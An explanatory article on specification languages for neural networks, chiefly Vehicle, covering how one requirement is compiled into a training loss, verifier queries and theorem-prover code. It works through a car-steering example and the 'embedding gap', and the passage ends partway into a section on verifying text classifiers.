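# Specification languages that compile one requirement into both a training loss and a verifier query

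## Requirements, training losses and verifiers: the background

A specification language for neural networks is a programming language in which an engineer writes down what a network must do, precisely enough for a compiler to process. In a few such languages, the compiler turns one requirement into both a loss term and a verifier query. The loss term steers the network's training towards meeting the requirement. The query goes to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the trained network meets the requirement on every relevant input. The best developed of these languages is Vehicle, created by a group of researchers based mostly in Britain and Australia, who first described it in 2022.

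These languages matter mainly for software that can hurt people, in aircraft, cars and medical devices. Engineers in those fields have to show which part of a program meets each safety requirement and how they checked it, but they can't identify such a part in a neural network.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example, reused in later papers on the language, of a network that steers a car along a straight road in a shifting cross-wind. The network takes two numbers, the current and previous readings of a position sensor, and returns one, a change to the car's sideways velocity. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed factors, called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing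 negative values with zero. Two networks with the same layout run the same program and behave differently only because their weights differ.

No programmer chooses the weights. A training algorithm starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to make a loss small. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples lie from the outputs that the examples call for. Gradient descent, the standard method, works out how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little (these rates together form the gradient), and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the full list of weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step is

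θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

and training repeats it many times over. Take a network with a single weight w that computes w·x, and one example that pairs the input 2 with the output 6. With squared error the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64. The next step moves w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. The weight closes in on 3, although the number 3 appears nowhere in the example or the procedure.

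Once the layout is fixed, then, whatever an engineer wants from the network has to reach the weights through the loss. An ordinary loss carries only the examples, and some requirements go beyond any set of examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give robustness as the standard case. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output:

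for all x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small constants. The condition covers every x near x̂, and almost none of those points occur in the training data. Very accurate image classifiers fail it: alter the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, and the network may name a different object.

In property-driven training, the engineer writes the requirement as a logical formula. A differentiable logic, a set of rules for replacing "and", "or" and "for all" with arithmetic, converts the formula into a number that estimates how far the network is from satisfying it. Training adds this number, called the logical loss, to the ordinary loss. The gradient of the logical loss with respect to the weights guides training towards weights for which the formula holds (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*).

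Even then, the requirement has no identifiable location in the network. In ordinary software, a programmer limits a steering command with a line of code that a reviewer can find. A network's behaviour lies in its weights, and Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, assume, without proof, that it is practically impossible to match the values of automatically tuned weights to particular functions of the network. The surrounding code doesn't help either, since it consists of a few loops of multiplication and addition. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked test input exercised 100 per cent of a network's code. That coverage would reassure an engineer about ordinary software, but it means almost nothing for a network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional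 Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, point out that the network can't be split into pieces and reasoned about mathematically either, because the car's network processes readings of position but no quantity inside it reliably stands for position.

### What a verifier decides

An engineer can test a network by running it on chosen inputs. For the car, each input is a pair of real numbers, so ten million tests still leave infinitely many pairs untried, and the robustness failures of image classifiers show that a network can be right at one point and wrong very close by. A verifier settles a question about all the inputs in a region together. The question has the form

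for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

where P picks out the inputs of interest and Q describes the acceptable outputs. An input that satisfies P and whose output breaks Q is a counterexample. The verifier either finds one or proves that none exists, if it finishes.

For the car, P is the condition that both sensor readings lie within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road. The road is 6 metres wide and the sensor's error is at most 0.25 metres, so P covers every reading the car can receive while it is on the road. Q is the condition that the output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. This slightly extends the basic form, because Q involves the inputs as well as the output. In 2022 several kinds of verifier could not handle this extension. Marabou could, which was one reason Daggitt and colleagues chose it.

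A common way to check infinitely many inputs is to push a whole range of values through the network instead of a single input. Suppose a tiny network computes 2a − b and replaces a negative result with zero, and that a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. If Q requires an output of at most 3, this range proves that Q holds for every such a and b. If Q requires at most 1.5, the range is too wide for a proof, and a = 1 and b = 0 is a real counterexample. But a computed range can also be wider than the true one. Simple interval arithmetic places a − a between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Verifiers deal with this by computing tighter bounds and by splitting the region into smaller parts to check separately, which can take a very long time. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete even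 for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

In practice, a verifier gives one of three answers: a proof that the requirement holds, a counterexample, or "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the annual competition for these tools scores them. Each problem consists of a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. "Unknown" is a common and legitimate result, and it is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

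The size of network that verifiers can handle depends heavily on the question. One problem set in the 2026 competition uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The same competition includes vision transformers, which use the architecture behind large language models, but the team that proposed them cut them down to two and three layers so that verifiers could handle them. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is much smaller. It is a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with five measurements as input and five possible pieces of advice as output. One of its properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

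### Traceability

In engineering, traceability means recorded links between requirements and the work that implements and checks them. Under NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, managers of projects with the most critical kinds of software must keep links from each requirement to its design, from the design to the code, and from the requirement to the tests or other checks that verify it. The links must be traceable in both directions. Engineers can follow them forwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented or checked, and backwards to find "orphans", pieces of design or code that don't correspond to any requirement. When a requirement changes, they can also use the links to find everything that may have to change with it. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, has a similar rule. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification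 of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it requires each requirement to be traceable to lines of code, test cases and the results of those tests.

For a neural network, an engineer can still trace a requirement such as "the car stays on the road" to a verifier's result on a particular file of weights. But they can't trace it to the specific weights that implement it, only to the whole file. Tracing back from a weight to a requirement is worse, because no document records why the weight has its value. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes this point about aviation, where the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights.

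Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, were already looking for other links that could replace the missing one between a requirement and a line of code. Property-driven training offers a candidate. If a logical loss expressed the requirement during training, an engineer can record that this loss helped to shape the weights. This link is weaker than one to a line of code, because training with the loss adjusts the weights towards meeting the requirement but does not guarantee that the final weights meet it. The link is useful only if the loss and the verifier's query both express the requirement in the document.

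### One requirement, written three times

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Vehicle*, describe how engineers normally build a full safety argument. They train the network in a machine-learning framework, check it with a verifier, and reason about the car, the wind and the road in an interactive theorem prover, software in which a person builds a proof that the computer checks step by step. Each tool has its own input format, so the engineers write the requirement three times and have only their informal judgement that the three versions agree.

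The versions of the requirement look different. In the theorem prover, the limit on the car's sensor reading is 3.25 metres. The network's inputs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the same limit is 0.90625 in the verifier's file. That file also describes the opposite of the requirement, because the verifier searches for violations. In the training code, the requirement is a Python function that returns a penalty. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness condition for an image classifier that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard format for verifier queries. A person can make a mistake in writing any of these versions, and the tools will not detect it.

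Versions of a requirement can also differ even when everyone uses the same word for them. The 2022 Vehicle paper mentions four kinds of robustness in the literature. Suppose that, under the name "robustness", the training code penalises large changes in the output scores while the verifier checks whether the top-scoring label stays the same. If an image's two leading scores move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the training penalty is small, but the image fails verification because the top label has changed. If they move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the image passes verification despite a large training penalty.

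Cordeiro and colleagues draw the state of the field as a diagram with two parallel pipelines, one for training and one for verification. The property appears as "NN Property" in one and "NN Property*" in the other. A dotted line joins them, which in the diagram's key marks a connection that researchers want but have not established. The asterisk reflects a real difference, since researchers have found mismatches between training and verification objectives even for simple robustness properties. Cordeiro and colleagues want a single language in which the engineer states the property, with compilers that produce both versions.

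### From adversarial training to Vehicle

Training and verification developed separately before anyone tried to combine them. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the fragility of image classifiers in 2014, and machine-learning researchers responded with adversarial training. The 2018 version by Madry and colleagues, which trains only for robustness, searches the neighbourhood of each training example for the input on which the network does worst, adjusts the weights to do better on that input, and repeats. Over the same years, specialists in automated proof built the first verifiers for neural networks, including Reluplex, which proved properties of ACAS Xu in 2017.

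*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) extended the training method to other requirements. It translates constraints that combine comparisons using "and", "or" and "not" into losses that are zero exactly when the constraints hold, so adversarial training becomes one case among many. Users can also query a trained network, for example by requesting an image that two networks classify differently. DL2 came close to using one language for both training and verification, but it cannot prove that no counterexample exists, because it answers a query by minimising a loss until the loss reaches zero or time runs out.

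The 2022 Vehicle paper set out the fuller aim, that a specification "should be stated once" and then translated automatically for each tool used during the network's life cycle. The first version connected Marabou to Agda, an interactive theorem prover, but support for training was still only planned. The paper used the two tools to prove that the car never leaves the road. The network had over 20,000 nodes, far more than the task needed by the paper's own account, whereas earlier proofs in a theorem prover had covered networks of only 10 or 20. By the time of *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023), the compiler produced loss functions as well as verifier queries and Agda code.

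Vehicle took its present form in the 2025 paper. The paper uses the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a property stated in metres to one stated in rescaled inputs. It reports a computer-checked proof that the generated loss and the generated queries are equivalent "in some general sense", but it also states that training on the loss does not guarantee a network that satisfies the specification. Other tools compete with Vehicle on verification, notably CAISAR, which sends one specification to many verifiers, but of the eight existing tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only Vehicle supports training.

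In 2026, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues extended the theorem-prover export beyond Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues tested a new differentiable logic in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026). They trained networks on a formula, then used Vehicle and Marabou to check whether the trained networks satisfied the same formula.

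## How one property statement is written

The complete Vehicle specification for the car in the cross-wind takes fewer than twenty lines. Boyer, Green and Moore published the problem in 1990 with a hand-written controller, which Vehicle's developers replaced with a neural network.

### The car, the wind and the road

The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it as long as it is at most 3 units from the centre line. Time runs in steps. In each step the wind speed shifts by at most 1, and the sensor's error is at most 0.25. Daggitt and colleagues model one step in Agda with four updates, which amount to this:

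```
new wind speed = wind speed + wind shift
new position   = position + velocity + new wind speed
new reading    = new position + sensor error
new velocity   = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)
```

The car must never leave the road, however many steps it drives. A network verifier can't check this requirement, which concerns the wind, the road and an unlimited number of steps as well as the network. The engineer therefore needs a condition on the controller alone that is strong enough to keep the car on the road. In the vocabulary of the 2025 Vehicle paper, the requirement on the whole car is the system property, and the condition on the controller, still in metres, is the solution property. Here the solution property is the familiar condition on the readings and the output:

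if both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < output + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25

The expression "2 × current reading − previous reading" is a forecast of the car's next position, assuming the car moves as far again as it did between the last two readings. The sum of the controller's output and this forecast must be between −1.25 and 1.25. If the readings were 1 and then 2, the forecast is 3, which is at the edge of the road, so the controller must return a value between −4.25 and −1.75.

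The limit of 1.25 follows from the other numbers. Substituting the updates into one another gives

next position = output + 2 × position − previous position + wind shift

The controller receives only readings, so replacing the two positions with readings introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The wind shift contributes at most 1. The controller's part is below 1.25, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre. The next reading is therefore within 3.25 units of the centre, and the condition applies again at the next step. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, the argument covers every later step.

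These numbers leave no margin. If the sensor's error could reach 0.3, the limit on the readings would have to rise to 3.3 and the limit on the controller fall to 1.1. Vehicle does not find such a condition, and an engineer must know it before starting to write the specification. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding one usually takes deep expertise in the problem domain.

### The specification line by line

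In Vehicle, the solution property looks like this:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
type Change   = Tensor Real [1]

now    = 0
before = 1

@network
steer : Readings -> Change

plausible : Readings -> Bool
plausible r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

corrected : Readings -> Bool
corrected r =
  -1.25 < steer r ! 0 + 2 * (r ! now) - (r ! before) < 1.25

@property
staysOnRoad : Bool
staysOnRoad = forall r . plausible r => corrected r
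```

This is the specification from *Exporting to Agda*, a chapter of the Vehicle language's tutorial, with the names and layout changed. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and `Tensor Real [2]` is a list of two real numbers. `now` and `before` are the two positions in that list, counted from 0, and `r ! now` is the current reading. `plausible` and `corrected` are ordinary functions that return true or false. The last line combines them into the requirement that, for every pair of readings `r`, if `r` is plausible, then the network's output for `r` is an adequate correction.

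The first `forall`, inside `plausible`, ranges over the two positions in the list, so the compiler can write out both comparisons. The second, in the last line, ranges over all pairs of real numbers, which no program could list. Vehicle also has `exists`, for requirements that at least one input must meet. Both quantifiers are first-class, meaning that an engineer can use them inside other expressions and functions, as in `plausible`.

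The condition `plausible r` is necessary because an unrestricted `forall` covers every real number. The manual page *Quantifiers* in Vehicle's documentation warns that omitting such a restriction leads to spurious counterexamples. For the car, a verifier could return a reading of 1,000 metres, which the car can't receive while it is on the road.

Every number in this specification is in physical units. The version in the 2025 paper adds one function, which rescales the readings before they reach the network. The safety conditions stay in metres, so an automotive engineer can still check them without knowing any machine learning.

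### Networks, parameters, datasets and properties

Four kinds of declaration connect a specification to things outside it. Vehicle's manual has a page on each: *Networks*, *Parameters*, *Datasets* and *Properties*.

A `@network` declaration gives only the name and type of a network. The engineer supplies the trained network when running the compiler, as a file in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks, so the same specification can be used with many candidate networks. Each network must have a single input tensor and a single output tensor.

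A `@parameter` is a constant whose value the engineer also supplies at that point. The car's specification has none, but the sensor error would be a natural choice. With an error of up to e, the derivation above gives limits of 3 + e for the readings and 2 − 3e for the controller. An engineer who wrote these two formulas in place of 3.25 and 1.25 could change the sensor without editing the property.

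A `@dataset` brings in external data, which must currently be in the IDX format. Cordeiro and colleagues give a robustness specification for a handwritten-digit classifier that uses two datasets, one of images and one of labels, and a parameter for the largest permitted change to a pixel. The specification requires that the correct label keep the highest score for every permitted change to every image. The compiler infers the number of images from the files and stops with an error if there are more images than labels.

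`@property` marks a true-or-false statement, or a tensor of them, for Vehicle to check. For the digit classifier, `foreach` over the images gives a separate verdict for each image, while `forall` gives one verdict for the whole dataset.

### What the types catch

Vehicle's types include sizes, so `Tensor Real [2]` and `Tensor Real [3]` are different types. Types that can depend on values like this are called dependent types. If an engineer forgets that Vehicle counts from 0 and writes `before = 2` in the car's specification, the compiler rejects the specification before any training or verification starts, because a list of two has only positions 0 and 1. Vehicle's introductory tutorial gives a similar example for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, so position 5 fails to type-check. The compiler also rejects a 2-by-2 matrix if a row contains three numbers, an example from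 Vehicle's *Tensors*.

The compiler does not catch mistakes in what a formula means. If the engineer swaps `now` and `before`, both are still valid positions, and the compiler accepts a formula that makes its forecast from the readings in the wrong order. It does not catch unit mistakes either. The ACAS Xu tutorial has one type name for raw measurements and another for rescaled ones, but it defines the first as a synonym for the second, so an engineer who forgot to rescale could pass metres and radians to the network without a type error.

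### Statements that work for only one output

Vehicle accepts some statements that it can compile only into a loss, and others that it can compile only into a query. Verification restricts formulas more than training does. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a property can't multiply a quantified variable by itself or by another quantified variable. It also can't place an `exists` inside a `forall`, as in "for every output y there is an input x that produces it". Vehicle can compile powers, logarithms and exponentials for training, but doesn't yet support them for verification.

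The `foreach` form of the robustness property gives one verdict per image and works for verification, but Vehicle can't yet generate a training loss from it. An engineer who wants both outputs can write two properties that use the same definition of robustness, one with `foreach` for the verifier and one with `forall` for the loss. The shared definition keeps the two properties close, but the engineer has to write the last line twice. The car's property doesn't need this workaround because it contains only sums, comparisons and a single `forall` over the readings.

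### Other ways to state a property

Without a language like Vehicle, an engineer can write the verifier's query directly in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 has no functions and no variables that stand for whole tensors, so a query about images grows with the number of pixels. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a query can refer to only one network, so it can't compare two, and that it can't refer to a network's internal neurons or to a dataset. The engineer also has to negate the requirement by hand. For the car, this means asking for plausible readings that make the expression either at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. Version 1.0 has no formal semantics, so nobody can prove that a tool reads or writes it correctly. Version 2.0 adds a formal semantics, but VNN-LIB remains a query language, meant as a target for higher-level languages.

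CAISAR, which targets many verifiers, comes closest to Vehicle as a language for verification. Its specification language derives from WhyML, an established language for program verification, and it can handle datasets and several networks at once. But it has no dependent types. Cordeiro and colleagues print a robustness example in both languages, and the CAISAR version includes a condition that the altered image has the same length as the original, which the type already guarantees in Vehicle.

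DNNV also connects one property to several verifiers. It has its own specification language, DNNP, which lacks strong typing. NeSAL is another proposed specification language, but it has no implementation.

Researchers who work on training have their own specification languages. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) treats a specification's syntax as part of the differentiable logic. On that view, DL2 already contains a specification language. Flinkow and colleagues have a framework for property-driven training in the machine-learning library PyTorch that produces a loss and leaves verification to other tools.

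None of these training tools lets users directly state a requirement about a sequence of events, such as "the car reaches the exit and never touches the barrier before then". Temporal logics are designed for this. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) defines one in the theorem prover Isabelle, proves that its loss function is correct, and generates PyTorch code from the definition. The networks learned to satisfy the constraints, but the proofs are about the loss function, so they do not establish that any particular trained network satisfies a constraint on every input.

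| Language or tool | Form of the property | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0 | Constraints that describe a violation | Nothing further: the file is the verifier query |
| CAISAR | Typed language based on WhyML | Queries for many verifiers |
| DNNV | DNNP, without strong typing | Queries for several verifiers |
| NeSAL | Proposed language | Nothing, as it has no implementation |
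| DL2 | Comparisons with "and", "or" and "not" | Training loss |
| Flinkow and colleagues' framework | Property in a PyTorch program | Training loss |
| Chevallier and colleagues | Temporal logic in Isabelle | Training loss, with a proof about the loss function |
| Vehicle | Typed language with quantifiers and tensor sizes | Training loss, verifier queries and theorem-prover code |

### Why Vehicle is a separate language

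Most designers who connect automatic solvers to a theorem prover put the specification language inside the prover, but Vehicle's developers kept theirs outside. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues argue that a prover can't handle realistic networks. PyTorch has about 3,500 kinds of operation, while earlier attempts to verify a trained network inside a prover supported only three and had difficulty scaling. They also doubt that machine-learning engineers would agree to work in a theorem prover, and they know of no prover that can connect to the training libraries.

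Chevallier and colleagues' work weakens this last argument, since their PyTorch code comes from Isabelle. But their work covers only one temporal logic and generates no verifier queries, so the argument about scale still stands. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, with a separate language, anyone who relies on the final proof must also trust Vehicle's compiler to give the specification the same meaning as the prover does. They consider this risk low because the language is small.

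### What the current release supports

For training, Vehicle generates losses for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The 2025 paper listed five differentiable logics, but Vehicle's *Training with a specification* page now lists two, DL2 and one named after Vehicle. Engineers can also define their own logic in the specification language, as Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* shows. The training page lists DL2 as the default in one place and the Vehicle logic in another, so choosing the logic explicitly is safer for anyone who needs a record of how a network was trained.

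Marabou is the only verifier that Vehicle can run, according to the version 0.26.1 edition of Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*. The compiler can also write its queries in VNN-LIB format, so an engineer can use them with another verifier. Daggitt (2026) gives the format as VNN-LIB 2.0 in a June talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*.

Support for theorem provers varies more. The 2026 paper reports exports to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, with a proof in each that the car stays on the road. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* lists only Agda and Rocq as options for the export command. Both provers can check through Vehicle whether the stored verification result still matches the network file. The same page describes an Isabelle export without that check, so the user must keep the exported specification up to date. Daggitt estimates that supporting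 another prover takes about 800 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler and 200 in the prover.

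## The embedding gap between real-world quantities and input vectors

The car's specification gives every limit in metres, but the trained network receives numbers between 0 and 1. A verifier's proof is about those numbers, so it supports a claim about the car only if someone has defined how they relate to distances in metres. This takes a few lines of algebra for the car, but nobody has a complete method for photographs or sentences.

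### Four functions and three properties

In the 2025 Vehicle paper, Daggitt and colleagues describe the connection in general terms. They start with a program, s(·), that is complete except for one function that nobody knows how to write by hand. The dot marks the missing function. For the car, s models the wind, the road and the car's motion, and the missing function is the controller.

Sensor readings in metres belong to the problem space, the quantities that people reason about. A network works only on vectors of real numbers, and it learns best when those numbers have been scaled to a standard range. To fill the empty place with a network, the engineer therefore needs three functions:

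- the embedding function e, which turns problem-space values into an input vector
- the network f, which turns an input vector into an output vector
- the unembedding function u, which turns the output vector into a meaningful result

The composition u ∘ f ∘ e applies e first, then f, then u, and the finished program is s(u ∘ f ∘ e). In the car, e rescales the two readings, and u changes nothing because the network's output is already a change in velocity. In an image classifier, e might shrink a photograph and rescale its pixel values, and u might pick the label with the highest score.

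Each level has its own property. The system property, Ψ, concerns the whole program, which for the car means the requirement to stay on the road. The solution property, Φ, concerns u ∘ f ∘ e, and for the car it is the condition in the Vehicle specification. The network property, Ξ, concerns f alone and is stated only in terms of vectors.

### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues split the proof that the finished program satisfies Ψ into three lemmas. The names on the left are for convenience:

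```
system lemma:      for every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))
embedding lemma:   for every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
network lemma:     Ξ(f)
```

Here h is any function that could fill the empty place in the program, and g is any network with the right numbers of inputs and outputs. The network lemma gives Ξ(f). The embedding lemma with g = f then gives Φ(u ∘ f ∘ e), and the system lemma with h = u ∘ f ∘ e gives the goal, Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)).

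Only the network lemma depends on the trained weights. An engineer who retrains the car's network has to prove that lemma again, but can keep the other two as long as the embedding and the properties stay the same. The system lemma doesn't involve a network, so it also applies to a hand-written controller that satisfies Φ.

The implications hold in only one direction. A controller that violates Φ for some pair of readings might still keep the car on the road, for instance because the car never produces that pair. A counterexample from the verifier shows that this proof fails, but showing that the car is unsafe requires a further argument.

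### Why the embedding lemma falls between the tools

Interactive theorem provers are good at proving the system lemma. The car's proof in Agda proceeds by induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors, and each step uses the algebra behind the limits of 3.25 and 1.25. Specialised verifiers are better suited to the network lemma. According to Daggitt and colleagues, they have handled networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network verified purely inside a theorem prover has a few hundred.

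The embedding lemma suits neither kind of tool. A verifier checks one particular network, but the lemma is about every possible network g. The lemma also involves e and u, which may contain arbitrary code and discrete values that the verifier cannot represent.

A theorem prover can represent such functions, but its user would have to write down Ξ and reason about it. For an image classifier, Ξ may involve tens of thousands of inputs, none of which means anything on its own. In the seminar talk *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) call both kinds of prover "a bad match" for this step. The 2025 paper calls the lack of a practical method for it the "embedding gap".

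Vehicle's compiler derives Ξ from Φ, e and u, all of which the engineer writes in the specification. The engineer never has to read Ξ. If the compiler is correct, the embedding lemma holds for every specification it accepts, so one proof about the compiler replaces a separate proof for each project.

Another option is to define Ξ(g) as Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e). The embedding lemma is then true by definition, but the verifier has to handle e and u after all. CAISAR can do something close to this. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes how to encode parts of a specification as ONNX operators within the network. For the car, the rescaling would become an extra first layer, and the verifier's input variables would be in metres.

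This works only for calculations that the verifier supports as layers, and it changes the file under test. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, object to the similar practice of merging several networks into one file, because the engineer then verifies something other than what will run. The CAISAR paper leaves open how much of a specification should move into the network.

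### The car: an exact translation

The car's embedding maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. For a single reading r it is

e(r) = (r + 4) / 8

so 3.25 metres becomes 7.25 / 8 = 0.90625, and −3.25 metres becomes 0.75 / 8 = 0.09375. These are the limits on the inputs in Ξ.

To find the condition on the output, reverse the map. An input x corresponds to a reading of 8x − 4 metres. Let x₀ be the input for the current reading, x₁ the input for the previous one, and y the network's output. The expression in Φ becomes

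y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4

In Φ this has to lie between −1.25 and 1.25. Adding 4 throughout gives the whole of Ξ:

if x₀ and x₁ both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

As a check, the earlier readings of 1 and then 2 metres give the inputs x₁ = 0.625 and x₀ = 0.75. Then 16x₀ − 8x₁ = 7, so y must lie between −4.25 and −1.75, the same range that the specification in metres gave.

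Vehicle's compiler finds this condition automatically by eliminating the variables in metres. Vehicle can also convert the verifier's counterexamples back to metres. For example, a counterexample at x₀ = 0.9 and x₁ = 0.5 becomes readings of 3.2 and 0 metres, which an automotive engineer can interpret.

The translation is exact because e pairs each reading with exactly one number. The verifier checks a square of inputs that contains the vector for every plausible pair of readings and nothing else. With other embeddings, the verifier's region may be too large or too small. If it is too large, a proof still covers every real case, so the embedding lemma holds, but the verifier may report a counterexample that matches no real case. If it is too small, the embedding lemma fails, because the verifier can succeed while real cases go unchecked.

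### Yes/no inputs

Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two possible values, "yes" and "no", which e encodes as 0 and 1. The exact constraint for the verifier is "x = 0 or x = 1". Each "or" makes verification require much more computation, and ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. The usual solution is to allow every value from 0 to 1, so the verifier also checks inputs such as 0.97, which represent neither "yes" nor "no".

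This makes the region too large. A proof remains valid, but the network may fail verification because of inputs that don't represent real answers. Suppose a small network computes 1 − |2x − 1|, and Ξ requires an output of at most 0.5. The two real answers are x = 0 and x = 1, and the network meets the requirement at both because its output is 0. At x = 0.5 the output is 1, so the verifier reports a violation.

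An engineer can recognise this counterexample as meaningless, but rejecting it doesn't prove that the network is right for "yes" and "no". Proving that requires a separate query for each value, which is practical only when there are few combinations. The engineer could instead train the network to behave well at 0.5 too, but this would devote training effort to a situation that can't occur.

### Embeddings that cannot be inverted

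The car's translation depended on recovering each reading from the network's input. Some embeddings make this impossible because they discard information. Suppose e shrinks an image by replacing each pair of neighbouring pixels, a and b, with their average, x = (a + b) / 2. An average of 0.5 could come from two grey pixels or from a black one and a white one.

The embedding lemma can still be true in such a case. Suppose Φ requires the right label whenever each original pixel changes by at most 0.1. The average then also changes by at most 0.1, so the verifier only needs to check every shrunken image within that distance. A person can see this immediately, but the compiler algorithm that Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe has to solve equations for the problem-space variables. Here it has one equation for two unknowns, so it stops with an error.

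The algorithm can also fail when the embedding has an inverse. It relies on a separate equation solver, so engineers can use only embeddings that the solver can handle. With a solver for linear equations, the compiler accepts the car's rescaling but rejects an embedding that takes the logarithm of a distance, even though each logarithm corresponds to exactly one distance.

Training doesn't need the inverse of the embedding e, because the training code can compute a loss by picking a value in the problem space and running e forwards. An embedding can therefore work for the loss even if the compiler can't turn it into a query.

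Some embeddings discard information that the network needs. If the car's network received only the distance from the centre line, and not the side, readings of 1 and then 2 metres would produce the same inputs as readings of −1 and then −2. Φ requires corrections in opposite directions in these two situations, so no network could satisfy it, and the engineer would have to change the embedding.

### Images and the balls around them

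For an image classifier, the embedding may be as simple as the car's, but nobody can write Φ. A requirement such as "every picture of a stop sign gets the label 'stop sign'" needs a formula that picks out the pictures of stop signs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that such a formula would have to cover every position, shape and orientation of a sign in terms of pixels. An engineer who had it could turn it into a detector and would not need machine learning.

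Machine-learning researchers call the set of inputs that a network will actually meet the data manifold. It is usually a small part of the input space, since most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications normally approximate the manifold by small regions around known examples. For an image x̂ and a small number ε, the region is

B(x̂, ε) = the set of all x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε

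which is called an ε-ball. If the distance ‖x̂ − x‖ is the largest change to any single pixel, the "ball" is really a cube, and each pixel may vary by up to ε independently of the others. Verifiers handle cubes easily because each input simply has a lower and an upper limit.

The engineer then replaces the original requirement with a weaker one, that every image within ε of a listed example gets that example's label. The embedding lemma is straightforward for this weaker Φ. But a photograph of a stop sign from a new angle, or with snow on it, can differ from every listed example by far more than ε, so a proof of the weaker requirement doesn't cover it.

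The hard part is now proving the system lemma. To prove that a car stops at every stop sign, an engineer needs a Φ that covers every view of a stop sign. A network that gives correct labels near 10,000 or even 100 million examples may still mislabel other views. Daggitt and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that Vehicle's method needs a suitable specification, and so does not currently apply easily to computer vision or language.

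### Text

For text, even balls around input vectors are not a reasonable approximation. Slightly changing every pixel of a photograph gives another photograph, but slightly changing a sentence's vector usually gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much this matters. They trained small classifiers for two tasks. One was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, because proposed laws would make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. The other was to recognise medical questions so that a chatbot could avoid answering them. In both cases, e is itself a neural network, Sentence-BERT, trained to give sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors.

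They first put a tiny cube around the vector of each relevant training sentence, with ε = 0.005. The verifier ERAN proved that the classifier labelled every point correctly in 88.67 per cent of the cubes for robot questions and 97.86 per cent of those for medical questions. These results look strong on their own.

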